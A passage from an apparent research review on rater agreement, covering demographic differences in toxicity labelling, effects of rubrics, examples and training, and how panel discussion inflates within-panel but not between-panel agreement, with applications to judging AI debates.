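Low agreement in a whole pool could hide groups that agree strongly among themselves. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) presents a form for documenting who labelled a dataset and how, and includes a hypothetical example of this pattern. In the example, 20,000 tweets have a Fleiss' kappa of 0.25 for toxicity across all raters, but many demographic groups have high internal agreement and differ significantly from the majority. In the real ratings from DICES-350, D3 and the image dataset, agreement was low within groups too, and no group had an alpha above 0.30.

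Low agreement alone does not show why raters disagree. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) compared several datasets and found that demographics predicted ratings well in a toxicity dataset with an alpha of 0.27, but only weakly in a chatbot safety dataset with an alpha of 0.24.

Even in a single dataset, the answer can depend on the statistical model. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) asked 262 people, recruited to match the US population by sex, age and race, to rate 1,500 Reddit comments for offensiveness from 1 to 5. The ratings are part of a larger dataset called POPQUORN. Agreement among the raters, measured by alpha, was 0.29. Men and women did not differ significantly in their ratings, but Black raters scored the same comments about 0.29 points higher than white raters, and people aged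 60 to 64 scored them 0.31 points higher than people aged 18 to 25.

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed these ratings and found that no demographic trait had a reliable effect on its own. Pei and Jurgens had allowed for some comments being more offensive than others, but not for some people being harsher raters than others. Each person rated about 50 comments, so a few harsh raters in a small group could make the whole group look harsh. Once Maurer and colleagues allowed for this, the remaining effects came mostly from the wording of the comments, plus two interactions. In one, hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's. The paper also reports no reliable demographic effect in a separate hate speech dataset. Its method shrinks small, uncertain effects towards zero, so small group differences may still exist.

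*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) reports a model of whether people labelled tweets as sexist. Differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variance, and demographics and unexplained error together accounted for the other 8%. Ethnicity and region had significant effects, but gender and age did not. The 92% is a share of variance, not a rate of agreement. The majority of women and the majority of men gave the same label to only 74% of the tweets.

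Other studies find larger group differences. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) reports that ethnicity and gender consistently help explain why ratings of toxic language polarise. One possible reason for the conflicting findings is that group differences run in opposite directions on different items and cancel out on average. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders gave lower toxicity ratings than members of the targeted group when posts were about Asian people, but higher ratings when posts were about Black people, LGBTQ+ people or women.

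Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) found something similar in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* They recruited three separate pools of raters in the United States: African American raters, LGBTQ raters, and raters who were neither. Each pool gave five ratings to each of the same 25,500 comments. The pools differed little in how often they called comments toxic overall. But on about 12% of the comments, the African American or LGBTQ pool's average differed from the third pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. Of those comments, 71% mentioned one of the two identities, compared with about half of the comments on which the averages were equal.

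Some of that 12% must be noise, because two random sets of five raters from a single pool would also differ by a point on some comments. But the study's design may also have lowered the figure by making the pools more alike, since Goyal and colleagues required at least 75% accuracy on a screening test and raters could discuss the task in a chatroom.

A difference between groups is also a poor guide to how any individual member will rate. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of this research, warns against predicting a person's ratings from a group's average, and notes that moral and psychological traits correlate with ratings too. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) argues that dividing raters into members and outsiders misses the range of views on reclaimed slurs within a community. Maurer and colleagues found that raters' attitudes strongly influenced their ratings. They also cite earlier work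 in which more conservative raters scored anti-Black statements as less toxic than other raters did, but posts in African American English as more toxic. Demographic balance doesn't guarantee a balance of beliefs like these, so it is better to ask raters about their beliefs directly, as Rahman and colleagues did.

### From raters to debate judges

These group differences would probably be larger or smaller in AI debate. Most of these raters reacted to a short text or image, and nobody argued for either answer. A debate judge hears the best case for both sides before deciding. That could bring groups closer together, because everyone weighs the same arguments, or push them further apart, if people mainly accept arguments that suit their existing beliefs.

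The method can be used in debate studies if enough judges from each group see the same debates. The permutation test has little power with small panels. With three judges from each of two groups, there are only 20 ways to assign the group labels, so even the clearest possible split can't give a p-value below 5%. With five from each, there are 252 ways.

The group association index is a poor choice for debates that divide people sharply. In the invented example, if verdicts are balanced, correcting for chance turns the 90% agreement within a camp and 30% across camps into 0.80 and −0.40. The index is their ratio, −2. Any value below 1 is supposed to mean that members agree more with outsiders than with each other, so a reader would wrongly conclude that these two united and opposed camps are internally divided. Subtracting cross-group from within-group agreement gives 1.20, which correctly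 shows a large gap.

Goyal and colleagues' results are also a reason to calculate agreement separately for each topic. If judges disagree mainly on questions about their own group or beliefs, a study with many neutral questions could report high average agreement even though its judges disagree on the few contested ones.

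## Experiments that change only the instructions given to raters

The experts who rated AI-generated images shared guidelines as well as training, so their agreement could have come from either. Studies that revise their guidelines partway through have a similar problem. In *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (2025), two annotators chose the same error label 63% of the time in the first batch and 76% in the third, after rewriting parts of the guidelines. But they also discussed their disagreements between batches, which could have raised agreement by itself.

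A cleaner test gives similar people the same items under different instructions. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, did this with hate speech. They recruited 60 people in the UK through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not, in the same order. Only the prompt differed:

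- The descriptive group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and had to disregard what other people might think.
- The prescriptive group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and had to disregard personal feelings. The prompt linked to detailed criteria.
- The control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group, but had only a short definition of hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group or its members.

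| Group | Raw agreement | Expected by chance (calculated from the other columns) | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive (own view) | 73.9% | 67% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive (detailed criteria) | 93.7% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Control (short definition) | 72.5% | 68% | 0.15 |

Kappa was about four times as high in the prescriptive group, which had detailed criteria, as in the descriptive group, whose members gave their own views. Chance agreement was similar in all three groups, so the prescriptive group didn't agree more just because its members used one label more often. The control group had only a short definition, which had no detectable benefit for agreement. It also disagreed about much the same posts as the descriptive group, and Röttger and colleagues infer that people with little instruction fall back on their own views.

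Röttger and colleagues used only posts whose three labels from an earlier project had split two to one. People often agree about clear cases without any guidelines, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary posts. The comparison between the prescriptive and control groups is also imperfect, because the control prompt did not ask people to set their feelings aside. Most importantly for debate, Röttger and colleagues tested only one set of detailed criteria. Giving another 20 people different criteria of the same length would have shown how much the verdicts depend on whose criteria the raters receive.

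### Asking for a view or asking for a rule

Descriptive annotation works like a survey and suits a researcher who wants to know what people believe. In prescriptive annotation, all raters apply one belief set out in the guidelines, which suits, for example, a social media company that needs posts labelled according to its content policy. Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach better in general, but they criticise datasets whose creators do not say which they intended, because the resulting labels neither capture a range of beliefs nor reflect one consistently.

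When raters are asked for their own views, disagreement may reflect real differences of opinion, and a low kappa is not a sign of bad work. When they are asked to apply a rule, disagreement means that someone has misapplied it or that the rule is unclear or incomplete, and the researcher should find out which.

Whether instructions should aim to minimise disagreement depends on the subject matter. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes content that guidelines can define well from content that people can only judge from their own background and beliefs. Researchers should minimise disagreement about the first kind but expect some valid disagreement about the second. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) makes a related distinction between disagreement caused by vague criteria, which tighter definitions can reduce, and disagreement that arises because the evidence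 itself supports several conclusions.

Debate studies can use judges for either aim. A researcher who wants to know whether debate brings people with different outlooks to the same answer has to ask judges for their own views. Someone testing whether judges can apply a company's safety policy should give them the policy. It is a mistake to give judges a detailed rule and then report their agreement as if each had made up their own mind.

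### How a rubric settles a debate in advance

Suppose two AI systems debate whether a city should close its centre to cars. Judges score each side on two considerations, and their typical scores are as follows (all the numbers in this example are invented):

| | Close the centre | Keep it open |
|---|---|---|
| Public health, out of 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Shops and commuters, out of 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Total under rubric A (health counts for 70%) | 6.5 | 4.9 |
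| Total under rubric B (health counts for 30%) | 4.5 | 6.1 |

Twenty judges use rubric A and another twenty use rubric B. Individual scores vary a little, so 19 of the 20 judges using rubric A choose to close the centre, and 19 of the 20 using rubric B choose to keep it open. Raw agreement is 90% within each group, but judges from different groups agree only 9.5% of the time.

Judges without a rubric would have to choose their own weights. With these scores, any judge who gives health more than half the weight will favour closing the centre. If 11 of 20 judges favour closing it and the other 9 don't, raw agreement, measured as the share of pairs of judges who agree, is 48%.

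These judges all think one side won on health and the other on shops and commuters. They disagree only about how much each consideration should count, and the rubric fixes that before the debate starts. The 90% agreement is therefore good evidence that judges read the transcript alike and can do the weighted sum, but it is no evidence that the weights are right, because the judges didn't choose them. If the debate question has a right answer, 19 of the 20 judges in one of the groups are wrong.

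Correcting for chance would not reveal the problem, since kappa over many such debates with balanced verdicts would be about 0.80 under either rubric. Training could make the problem worse, since debaters who know that judges use rubric A have a reason to focus on health. Anyone judging by a different standard would then find less in the transcripts about shops and commuters.

A rubric probably has less effect on who wins when the debate is about a question of fact, because judges are more likely to agree about what should count as evidence. They can still disagree about how far to trust an official source compared with a witness, for example, and a rubric that settles this could change the verdict.

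### Worked examples

Instructions often include a few worked examples, and people may copy more from them than the researcher intended. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 datasets for testing how well AI systems understand language. Crowdworkers wrote the questions after reading instructions with sample questions. On average, 73% of the samples in a dataset's instructions followed a single word pattern, and so did about 60% of the questions they wrote. One set of instructions asked for questions about the duration of events and gave three samples, all using the words "how long". Of the resulting questions, 88% followed that pattern.

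To test whether people would have written "how long" even without samples in the instructions, Parmar and colleagues ran an experiment with ten graduate students in language processing. With samples, 68% of the questions about duration used this dominant pattern, compared with 38% without them. In a second task, where the dominant pattern was "What is the name", the figures were 32% and 8%. Ten participants are too few to measure the effect precisely, but its direction was the same in both tasks.

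The crowdworkers wrote questions rather than judging answers, so the result applies to debate only by analogy. If the instructions for judges contained a single worked example, in which the winner quotes a source and the loser does not, judges might conclude that quoting sources wins debates. They would then agree more often, for a reason that appears nowhere in the written criteria. Adding more examples does not necessarily prevent this. In five of the 14 datasets, the pattern was more common in the crowdworkers' questions than in the examples they were shown, and those datasets had relatively many examples. Parmar and colleagues recommend varied examples, with a different random selection for each person.

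### Training and feedback for grant reviewers

Training can make raters more consistent without changing the written criteria. Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, tested a short training video with 75 professors of public health, who scored brief summary descriptions on the scale that the US National Institutes of Health uses for grant proposals. Reliability, measured by the intraclass correlation (a statistic for numerical scores that is 1 when raters agree perfectly), was 0.89 with the video and 0.61 without it. The video also made scores more accurate, where an accurate score was the point on the scale that the description corresponded to. This shows that the professors learned to apply the scale, but the experiment did not test whether the scale picks out good research.

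Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues (2021), in *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, randomly assigned 42 reviewers at a Norwegian health foundation to two kinds of feedback. One group received two reports comparing each reviewer's own scores with those of the whole committee. The other received a single general report giving the number of proposals in the previous round and the overall spread of scores. Reviewers worked separately, first deciding whether each proposal was eligible and then scoring the eligible ones from 1 to 10.

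The individual reports made no detectable difference to agreement on scores. From 2017 to 2018, the average gap between two reviewers of the same proposal fell from 2.2 to 1.9 points with individual feedback and from 2.0 to 1.8 with general feedback. In 2018, about half of the pairs in each group gave scores within one point of each other. Both groups improved slightly, but the study had no group without feedback, so the improvement may have come from another year's experience. Hesselberg and colleagues point out that the reports described how reviewers used the scale but gave no guidance on how to interpret or weigh the criteria. In the debate about cars, this would be like telling judges that they score more generously than their colleagues without telling them how much health should count.

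Agreement on eligibility rose from 86% to 93% in the group with general feedback, whose report did not mention eligibility, but only from 83% to 84% in the other group. The difference was statistically significant, but Hesselberg and colleagues could not explain it and suspect an artefact.

The published counts suggest that agreement rose because reviewers became more lenient. There is little sign that they became better at telling proposals apart. Reviewers in the general group called about 91% of proposals eligible in 2017 and 96% in 2018, which raises the agreement expected by chance. Gwet's AC1, which Hesselberg and colleagues used because lopsided verdicts affect it less, rose from 0.83 to 0.93 in that group. Fleiss' kappa, calculated from the same counts, rose only from about 0.10 to 0.15 in that group and fell from about 0.20 to 0.08 in the other. These small changes in kappa mean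 little, because it is unstable when nearly all verdicts are the same.

Even successful training may need repeating. The evidence review *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* describes a trial at the British Medical Journal in which self-taught training helped reviewers find more errors in manuscripts, but the benefit did not appear to last.

### Rubrics for AI judges

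Two experiments from 2026 changed the rubrics that AI judges used. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether clearer wording makes judges agree more with people or only with each other. Five AI models scored texts with an existing rubric, and an AI editor then rewrote the clauses the models disagreed on most. In a control condition, the editor rewrote the same number of other clauses.

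On a set of news summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses of the rubric raised Krippendorff's alpha between the judges from 0.58 to 0.65, while rewriting the other clauses instead gave 0.57. The judges' correlation with human experts who had rated the same summaries did not improve. It was 0.50 under the original rubric and 0.49 after the rewrite, a difference well within the margin of error. Han and Kim suggest that the editor, who had no access to the experts' ratings, may have resolved an ambiguous clause differently from how the experts would have, leading all the judges to follow the same, possibly wrong, reading.

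The result held on only one of three datasets. On the other two, medical conversations and general chat, the rewrite did not raise agreement by the minimum that Han and Kim had set in advance. Three of the five judges and the editor were versions of Claude, which may have made it easier for those judges to interpret the new wording the same way.

In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026), three AI judges each wrote their own rubric for every writing task and then scored texts by two AI models. The average correlation between judges' scores was 0.22 for one model's texts and 0.25 for the other's. When the researchers gave the judges five shared headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) and let them write their own criteria under each, the correlations rose to 0.54 and 0.70. Sharing a complete rubric raised agreement slightly further for one model's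 texts and lowered it for the other's.

Song and colleagues conclude that the structure of a rubric accounts for about 62% of the agreement between judges. That figure depends on an unusually low starting point, since few studies ask every judge to invent a rubric. With an ordinary shared checklist, the correlations were already 0.64 and 0.67, so the five headings mostly recovered agreement that was lost when judges had to invent their own rubrics. People may also respond to headings differently from these models, given that a short definition did not improve agreement in Röttger and colleagues' control group.

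One of their examples shows how a shared checklist can omit the most important consideration. The task was to write an investor pitch for a Chinese education company, and the pitch projected rapid growth in after-school tutoring. Using the checklist, all three judges scored it above 9 out of 10, although China had banned for-profit tutoring of that kind in 2021. When the judges had to recall relevant background knowledge and write their own rubrics, they gave it 9.9, 6.5 and 3.7. Agreement fell because two of them had noticed a serious problem with the plan.

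### The case for shared rules

Content analysis, the systematic coding of texts into categories, has long relied on shared instructions to make coding reliable. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, argues that unreliable data make valid conclusions less likely, leave researchers unsure what they are analysing, and make the work hard for critics and other scholars to check. If two people apply the same instructions to the same text and get different results, the result depends on who did the coding. Agreement between people who worked separately is evidence that someone else could follow the instructions and reach the same result. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) similarly treats high agreement as a sign of clear guidelines and reproducible results.

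The debate about cars does not undermine this achievement. Its Rubric A is a clear rule that strangers can apply consistently, and many policies lack such a rule. People can also criticize a written rule. Röttger and colleagues note that people can read prescriptive guidelines and object to the belief they contain, whereas the weights that judges choose privately are hard to inspect. For example, someone who reads Rubric A can object that 70% is too much weight for health.

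Reproducible verdicts can still be wrong, however, and what agreement supports depends on the instructions behind it:

| Who agrees | What their agreement supports |
|---|---|
| Judges who give their own views | People like these judges tend to reach this verdict after the debate |
| Judges who apply one public rule | Others could apply the rule to similar debates and get the same verdicts |
| Judges who apply different reasonable rules | The verdict does not depend on which of those rules one prefers |

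In the debate about cars, the agreement within each group of 20 supports the claim about a public rule, and the 9.5% agreement between the groups shows that the choice of rule matters.

The claim about a public rule also requires the written text to contain everything judges need. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that AI judges came closest to human raters where a rubric described something visible in the text. They fell short where a score seemed to depend on knowledge the rubric left out, such as how an essay compares with those of other language learners. The data could not rule out other explanations, including biases that the AI judges share. Still, judges who learned a rule in a training session may share habits that its text does not mention, so the best way to test whether the rule is reproducible is to give only the text to people who missed the session.

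## Grant and hospital review panels before and after discussion

Judges can also develop a shared reading of a rule without a training session, by talking about the cases they judge. When judges confer, meaning that they discuss a case before giving their final verdicts, they usually agree more afterwards. Researchers can't tell from a single panel whether the judges have also judged better. They need at least two panels that judge the same cases without contact, so that they can compare within-panel agreement (among the members of one panel) with between-panel agreement (between the results of separate panels on the same item). Both should rise if discussion leads judges to the right answer, but only within-panel agreement will rise if discussion just leads the members of each panel to agree with one another.

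Hospitals and research funders use panels routinely, and a few researchers have given the same cases to several of them.

### Doctors in pairs

In a 2000 study of hospital care, 13 board-certified physicians reviewed the records of 95 patients who had suffered severe adverse events, such as kidney failure, linked to abnormal laboratory results. Each physician first worked alone, rating how far medical care had caused the event and how good the earlier care had been. They then met in pairs, discussed their disagreements, cleared up factual discrepancies and rated the record again.

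| Reliability (1 is perfect agreement) | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the event, within a pair | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Cause of the event, across pairs | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Quality of care, within a pair | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Quality of care, across pairs | 0.14 | 0.17 |

After discussion, a patient's rating still depended almost as much as before on which pair of reviewers received the record. A hospital with only one pair would have missed this and concluded that discussion made its ratings much more reliable, an improvement the researchers called illusory.

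Partners also agreed more than strangers before they had discussed the record. The researchers suggest that people who work in pairs learn to be consistent with each other. If so, when the same judges discuss ten debates in a row, the first nine discussions will influence their verdicts on the tenth, even if the study collects those verdicts privately before the judges discuss it.

### Two studies of grant committees

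Obrecht, Tibelius and D'Aloisio (2007), in *Examining the value added by committee discussion in the review of applications*, studied committees that awarded research fellowships. Two members assessed each proposal in depth before the meeting, using a detailed rating guide. At the meeting they presented their reviews and took questions, and then every member scored the proposal.

Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) made a more direct comparison in *Panel Discussion Does Not Improve Reliability of Peer Review for Medical Research Grant Proposals*. They randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels that assessed the same 65 applications to the Academy of Finland. In *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015) report that in both studies discussion reduced disagreement among individual reviewers but did not make the final score more reliable.

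*What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* (Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding, 2018) reports that the two panels studied by Fogelholm and colleagues agreed on 65 to 69% of outcomes. It also cites agreement of 73% and 75% in two early studies and 83% in a later comparison of two panels. These percentages are hard to compare without knowing what share of applications each panel approved. If each approved a fifth, for example, they would agree on 68% of applications by chance alone.

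### Four panels with the same applications

For *'Your comments are meaner than your score'* (2017), Pier, Raclaw and colleagues set up four panels modelled on those of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose real meetings are confidential. They recruited 42 scientists who had reviewed for the NIH, with 8 to 12 on each panel. Three panels met in person and one met by video. The panels reviewed 25 real applications for cancer research, with the names changed, and most applications went to three or four panels.

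In each panel, three assigned reviewers read each application and scored it from 1 (best) to 9 before the meeting. The panel then discussed only the better-scoring half of its applications, for about 15 minutes each. Afterwards, the three reviewers announced their final scores, and the other panel members recorded theirs privately.

| Krippendorff's alpha | Assigned reviewers before | Assigned reviewers after | Whole panel after |
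|---|---|---|---|
| Within panels (average) | 0.090 | 0.553 | 0.665 |
| Between panels | 0.231 | 0.095 | −0.052 |

Agreement within panels rose from almost zero to about 0.67, which Krippendorff treats as the minimum for tentative conclusions. Agreement between panels ended at about chance level. A meeting rule probably explains part of the last rise within panels, from 0.553 to 0.665. Members who had not reviewed an application had to score within the range its three reviewers had announced, or tell the panel that they were going outside it, so twelve scores given under this rule are far from independent.

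The table gives weaker evidence that the panels moved apart, because its "before" figures cover all 25 applications, while only discussed applications have final scores. For the discussed applications alone, between-panel alpha was already −0.012 before the meetings, and it stayed near zero afterward.

Pier and colleagues also looked at the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed. For each one, they measured the gap between the highest and lowest panel averages, which grew from 0.7 points before discussion to 1.3 after it (p = 0.051). But a panel discussed an application only if its own reviewers had scored it fairly well, so the comparison leaves out panels that started with a low opinion of it. Including those panels' preliminary averages for the same 12 applications makes the starting gap about 1.3 points too, though adding panels tends to widen the gap anyway. The study gives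 good evidence that discussion didn't bring the panels closer together, but only weak evidence that it drove them further apart.

Averaging separate scores does bring panels closer, but slowly. If single reviewers have reliability r, the average of k of them has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Across all four panels, alpha for the individual preliminary scores was 0.084. For three reviewers, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.22, close to the 0.231 that Pier and colleagues found between panels before discussion. To reach 0.67, each panel would need about 22 reviewers scoring separately. After discussion, agreement within panels reached 0.67 with only 8 to 12 people, but this did not indicate that another panel would reach similar scores.

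### What happened in the room

Pier and colleagues recorded the four meetings and identified what they call score calibration talk, in which a reviewer explained his or her own score or another member challenged it. They found 56 explanations and 15 challenges, which took up about half an hour in total.

One challenge concerned an application under the pseudonym Molloy. The first panel's three reviewers had given it an average of 3.0 before the meeting, and after the discussion all three announced a 4. The chair then remarked that the panel had raised serious concerns and that 4 was a very good score. Another member agreed, and the three reviewers changed their scores to 5 one after another. The second panel's reviewers also started at an average of 3.0 and ended there. A third panel's reviewers gave it 4.3 and never discussed it.

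The first panel may have moved from 3 to 4 because of weaknesses in the science. But it moved from 4 to 5 after a remark about what a 4 means, when nobody had mentioned a new fact about the proposal.

In the second panel, a member told a reviewer that his summary of a different application sounded more like a 5 than the 4 he had given. He defended the 4 by listing strengths, said he would give a 2 if the applicants fixed one weakness, and agreed that he was using the score to encourage them. So a 4 meant encouragement in this panel and high praise in another. In effect, each panel made up its own rubric as it went along, and outsiders could not tell what the scores meant.

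Some discussions seem more like reviewers learning from each other. In the third panel, one application had preliminary scores of 1, 5 and 3. The reviewer who had given the 5 said that a colleague's account of the application's strengths had shown him he was too harsh, and the scores became 2, 3 and 3. He may have missed something at first, but reviewers in the other three panels had given the same application averages of 4.0 or worse, so those panels didn't discuss it. We can't tell whether he corrected a mistake or gave way to an enthusiastic colleague.

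Panels with more challenges also had more changes of score (r = 0.98), while the number of explanations was only weakly correlated with score changes (r = 0.11). With only four panels, these correlations can't show that challenges caused the changes. Panels that disagreed more to begin with might have had more challenges and more changes of score.

### A small example

Suppose two panels of three reviewers each decide whether to fund two proposals. After discussion, everyone adopts the majority view of their own panel:

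| | Panel 1 before | Panel 2 before | Panel 1 after | Panel 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal X | fund, fund, reject | fund, fund, reject | all fund | all fund |
| Proposal Y | fund, fund, reject | fund, reject, reject | all fund | all reject |

Before discussion, one of the three pairs in each panel agrees on each proposal, so agreement within each panel is 33%. After discussion it is 100%, and a researcher who had only one panel would see only this increase. Agreement between the panels averages 50% both before and after discussion. Of the nine pairs made up of one member from each panel, five agree about Proposal X and four about Proposal Y before discussion. Afterwards, all nine agree about X and none about Y.

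Panels can also move apart, depending on what they converge on. Suppose the reviewers in one panel score a proposal 2, 4 and 6, and those in the other score it 3, 4 and 5. Both panels average 4. If each settles on its average, they give the same final score. If the reviewer who gave the 2 wins over the first panel and the one who gave the 5 wins over the second, the final scores are three points apart. A panel that follows its most persuasive member loses the benefit of averaging, and its score is then about as variable as a single reviewer's. (The most persuasive member need not be the one who speaks first: Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2023), in *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions*, found no evidence that the first speaker's opinion swayed decisions at a machine learning conference.)

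### Reviewers who agreed before they met

Panels in the Marie Curie Actions, a European Union programme that funds researchers' training and mobility, mostly settled near the average of their members' individual scores. Pina and colleagues analysed 24,897 proposals from 2007 to 2013. Three experts scored each proposal remotely from 0 to 100, then met in Brussels to agree on a single score.

The three experts' scores were already close before they met. For a typical proposal, the scores were an average of 5.4 points from their mean. The score the experts then agreed on had a correlation of 0.957 with that mean, and was less than 2 points from it for 61% of proposals. It differed from the mean by 10 points or more for only 1.5% of proposals, with increases about as common as decreases. Even when all three experts had started at least 10 points apart, the correlation was 0.917.

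Pina and colleagues suggest that agreement was high partly because competition was fierce and the proposals were good, but they add that a retrospective study cannot establish what influences agreement. The average agreed score was 79.8. Reviewers disagreed more about proposals with lower scores, and disagreement was most common in economics, the social sciences and the humanities. Pina and colleagues conclude that the average of the remote scores would be enough for most proposals, and that about 15% may need more discussion, for example because the reviewers' initial scores are far apart.

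However, if most proposals are good, reviewers' scores will be close even when they disagree about which proposals are better. The agreed scores had a standard deviation of 11 points. Three numbers drawn at random from a bell curve with that spread would be about 7 points from their own mean on average, so the observed average of 5.4 points is better than chance, but not by much. When two experts scored the same proposal on the same criterion, their scores correlated at only 0.29 to 0.37.

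Pina and colleagues also report a higher figure, an intraclass correlation of 0.67. This is probably the reliability of three experts' average score, since it would then imply about 0.40 for a single expert, in line with the correlations on separate criteria. If so, a second trio's average scores would correlate at about 0.67 with the first trio's. Nobody tested this, because no proposal went to two trios.

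Even 0.40 is far above the 0.084 in Pier and colleagues' study. Some of the gap may come from their choice of applications, all of which won funding either at once or after resubmission. Uniformly good applications differ little in quality, which lowers alpha even though it brings scores closer together in points.

### What discussion may add

Discussion can correct mistakes that averaging would leave in the score, such as a reviewer's misreading of a table. Every panel has the same facts, so if discussion often corrected important mistakes, separate panels should agree more afterwards. The physicians deliberately cleared up factual discrepancies, but reliability across pairs rose by only 0.03 to 0.04. They may have made some useful corrections, though apparently few that changed the ratings much. None of these studies reports how many factual mistakes reviewers corrected. Agreement between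 panels would also miss some improvements. If every reviewer overlooked the same flaw and every panel then found it, the panels would agree equally well before and after discussion.

Discussion can also bring in expertise that the assigned reviewers lack. *Peer review of health research funding proposals*, a systematic review, describes a US funder's panels in which patients and other stakeholders joined scientists for the second phase. Of the 25 proposals with the best scores after that phase, only 13 had been in the top 25 before it. The new members evidently influenced the result, and agreement among all types of reviewer appeared to rise after discussion. But there was no comparison group, so we don't know whether the second list was better, or whether the same people would have produced it by scoring separately.

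Oxley (2025), in *Meetings that matter*, offers a different defence, arguing that panel members who expect to discuss an application review it more systematically beforehand because they care about their reputation. This benefit arises before anyone speaks, so a debate study might get it by telling judges they will have to explain their verdicts, and still measure agreement on the verdicts they record before they meet.

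Sharing information probably helps debate judges less than it helps grant reviewers. Most members of a grant panel have not read the application and depend on the people who have. Debate judges can all read the full transcript, so they have less to learn from each other, although one judge may still notice a contradiction that the others missed.

Reviewers value discussion. Gallo, Schmaling and colleagues (2020), in *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*, surveyed 671 people who had recently served on panels. About 70% found the discussions useful for clarifying differences of opinion, 88% thought them fair and balanced, and 60% said they promoted the best science. The respondents may not be typical, since fewer than one in ten of the scientists contacted replied.

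Reviewers may also overestimate how much discussion matters. In the survey, 71% said that it was very or extremely effective in influencing the outcome. Yet Gallo and colleagues cite estimates that it moves only 10 to 13% of proposals across the funding line, though that is still a large number of applicants. A few respondents complained that assertive reviewers swayed quieter ones who had better reasons, and that members who had not read a proposal sided with the reviewer they liked. Reviewers can notice such pressure during a meeting, but they can't see what a different panel would have decided.

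## Citizens and mock jurors who deliberate with the like-minded

Nobody could have predicted which way a given grant panel would move, because its members had no known lean in common. A group whose members already lean the same way is easier to predict, because after discussion it tends to move further in that direction. Psychologists call this group polarization. On a scale from 0 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly for), a group that averaged 6 might end at 7.5, and a group that averaged 4 might end at 2.5. The members of each group usually end up closer together too, so agreement rises inside both groups while the groups move apart.

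### Boulder and Colorado Springs

In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) studied 63 Colorado citizens, some from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and the rest from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. They screened participants to make sure they fitted their city's reputation (Sunstein, 2009), then formed groups of about six, each with members from only one city.

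Every group discussed whether the United States should sign a treaty on global warming, whether employers should practise affirmative action, and whether states should allow civil unions for same-sex couples. People stated their opinions anonymously before and after the discussion.

On all three issues, the Boulder groups became more liberal on average and the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative, which widened the gap between the cities. Opinions within the groups also became less varied, so a researcher who studied only one city would have seen discussion produce agreement.

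People gave their final opinions anonymously, so they had little reason to fake agreement with the group. The shift is also unlikely to be a statistical effect of the screening. People selected for strong views usually give more moderate answers when asked again later, but these participants' answers became more extreme.

The experiment had only about ten groups, and members of a group influence each other, so the 63 final opinions were far from independent. Schkade and colleagues also had no mixed groups for comparison, so they could not tell how much of what the groups did came from their being like-minded.

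The researchers did not score the answers to these policy questions. But if the treaty question, for example, has a right answer, one city moved away from it even though agreement rose within both cities.

### How agreement and disagreement can rise together

A simple example shows how large this effect can be. Two panels of judges rate a proposal from 0 to 10. Panel A leans slightly against it and Panel B leans slightly for it, and each panel then discusses the proposal separately:

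| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Average in Panel A | 4.5 | 3 |
| Average in Panel B | 5.5 | 7 |
| Variance within each panel | 4 | 1 |
| Variance between the panel averages | 0.25 | 4 |
| Total variance | 4.25 | 5 |

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. When panels are the same size, the total variance is the variance within the panels plus the variance between their means. Each panel's mean is half a point from the overall mean of 5 before discussion, which adds 0.25 to the total, and two points from it afterwards, which adds 4. Each panel looks much more united, but opinions in the whole pool are more spread out. Panel membership accounts for 6% of the total variance before discussion and 80% afterwards.

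The same thing happens with yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose that everyone with a rating above 5 votes to approve the proposal and that ratings in each panel follow a bell curve. Before discussion, 40% of Panel A and 60% of Panel B would approve it. Afterwards, 2% and 98% would. In large panels, raw agreement changes as follows:

| Pairs of judges | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
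| From the same panel | 52% | 96% |
| From different panels | 48% | 4% |
| From the whole pool | 50% | 50% |

Two judges drawn at random from the pool agree exactly as often as they did before anyone spoke.

### Juries that award more than their members wanted

Discussion can also push nearly every group in the same direction. In *Deliberating about Dollars* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 2000), more than 3,000 jury-eligible people formed over 500 mock juries. Jurors first judged a case alone and then deliberated to reach a joint verdict. Some juries rated how severely a defendant should be punished, and others set punitive damages, the money a defendant pays as punishment on top of any compensation.

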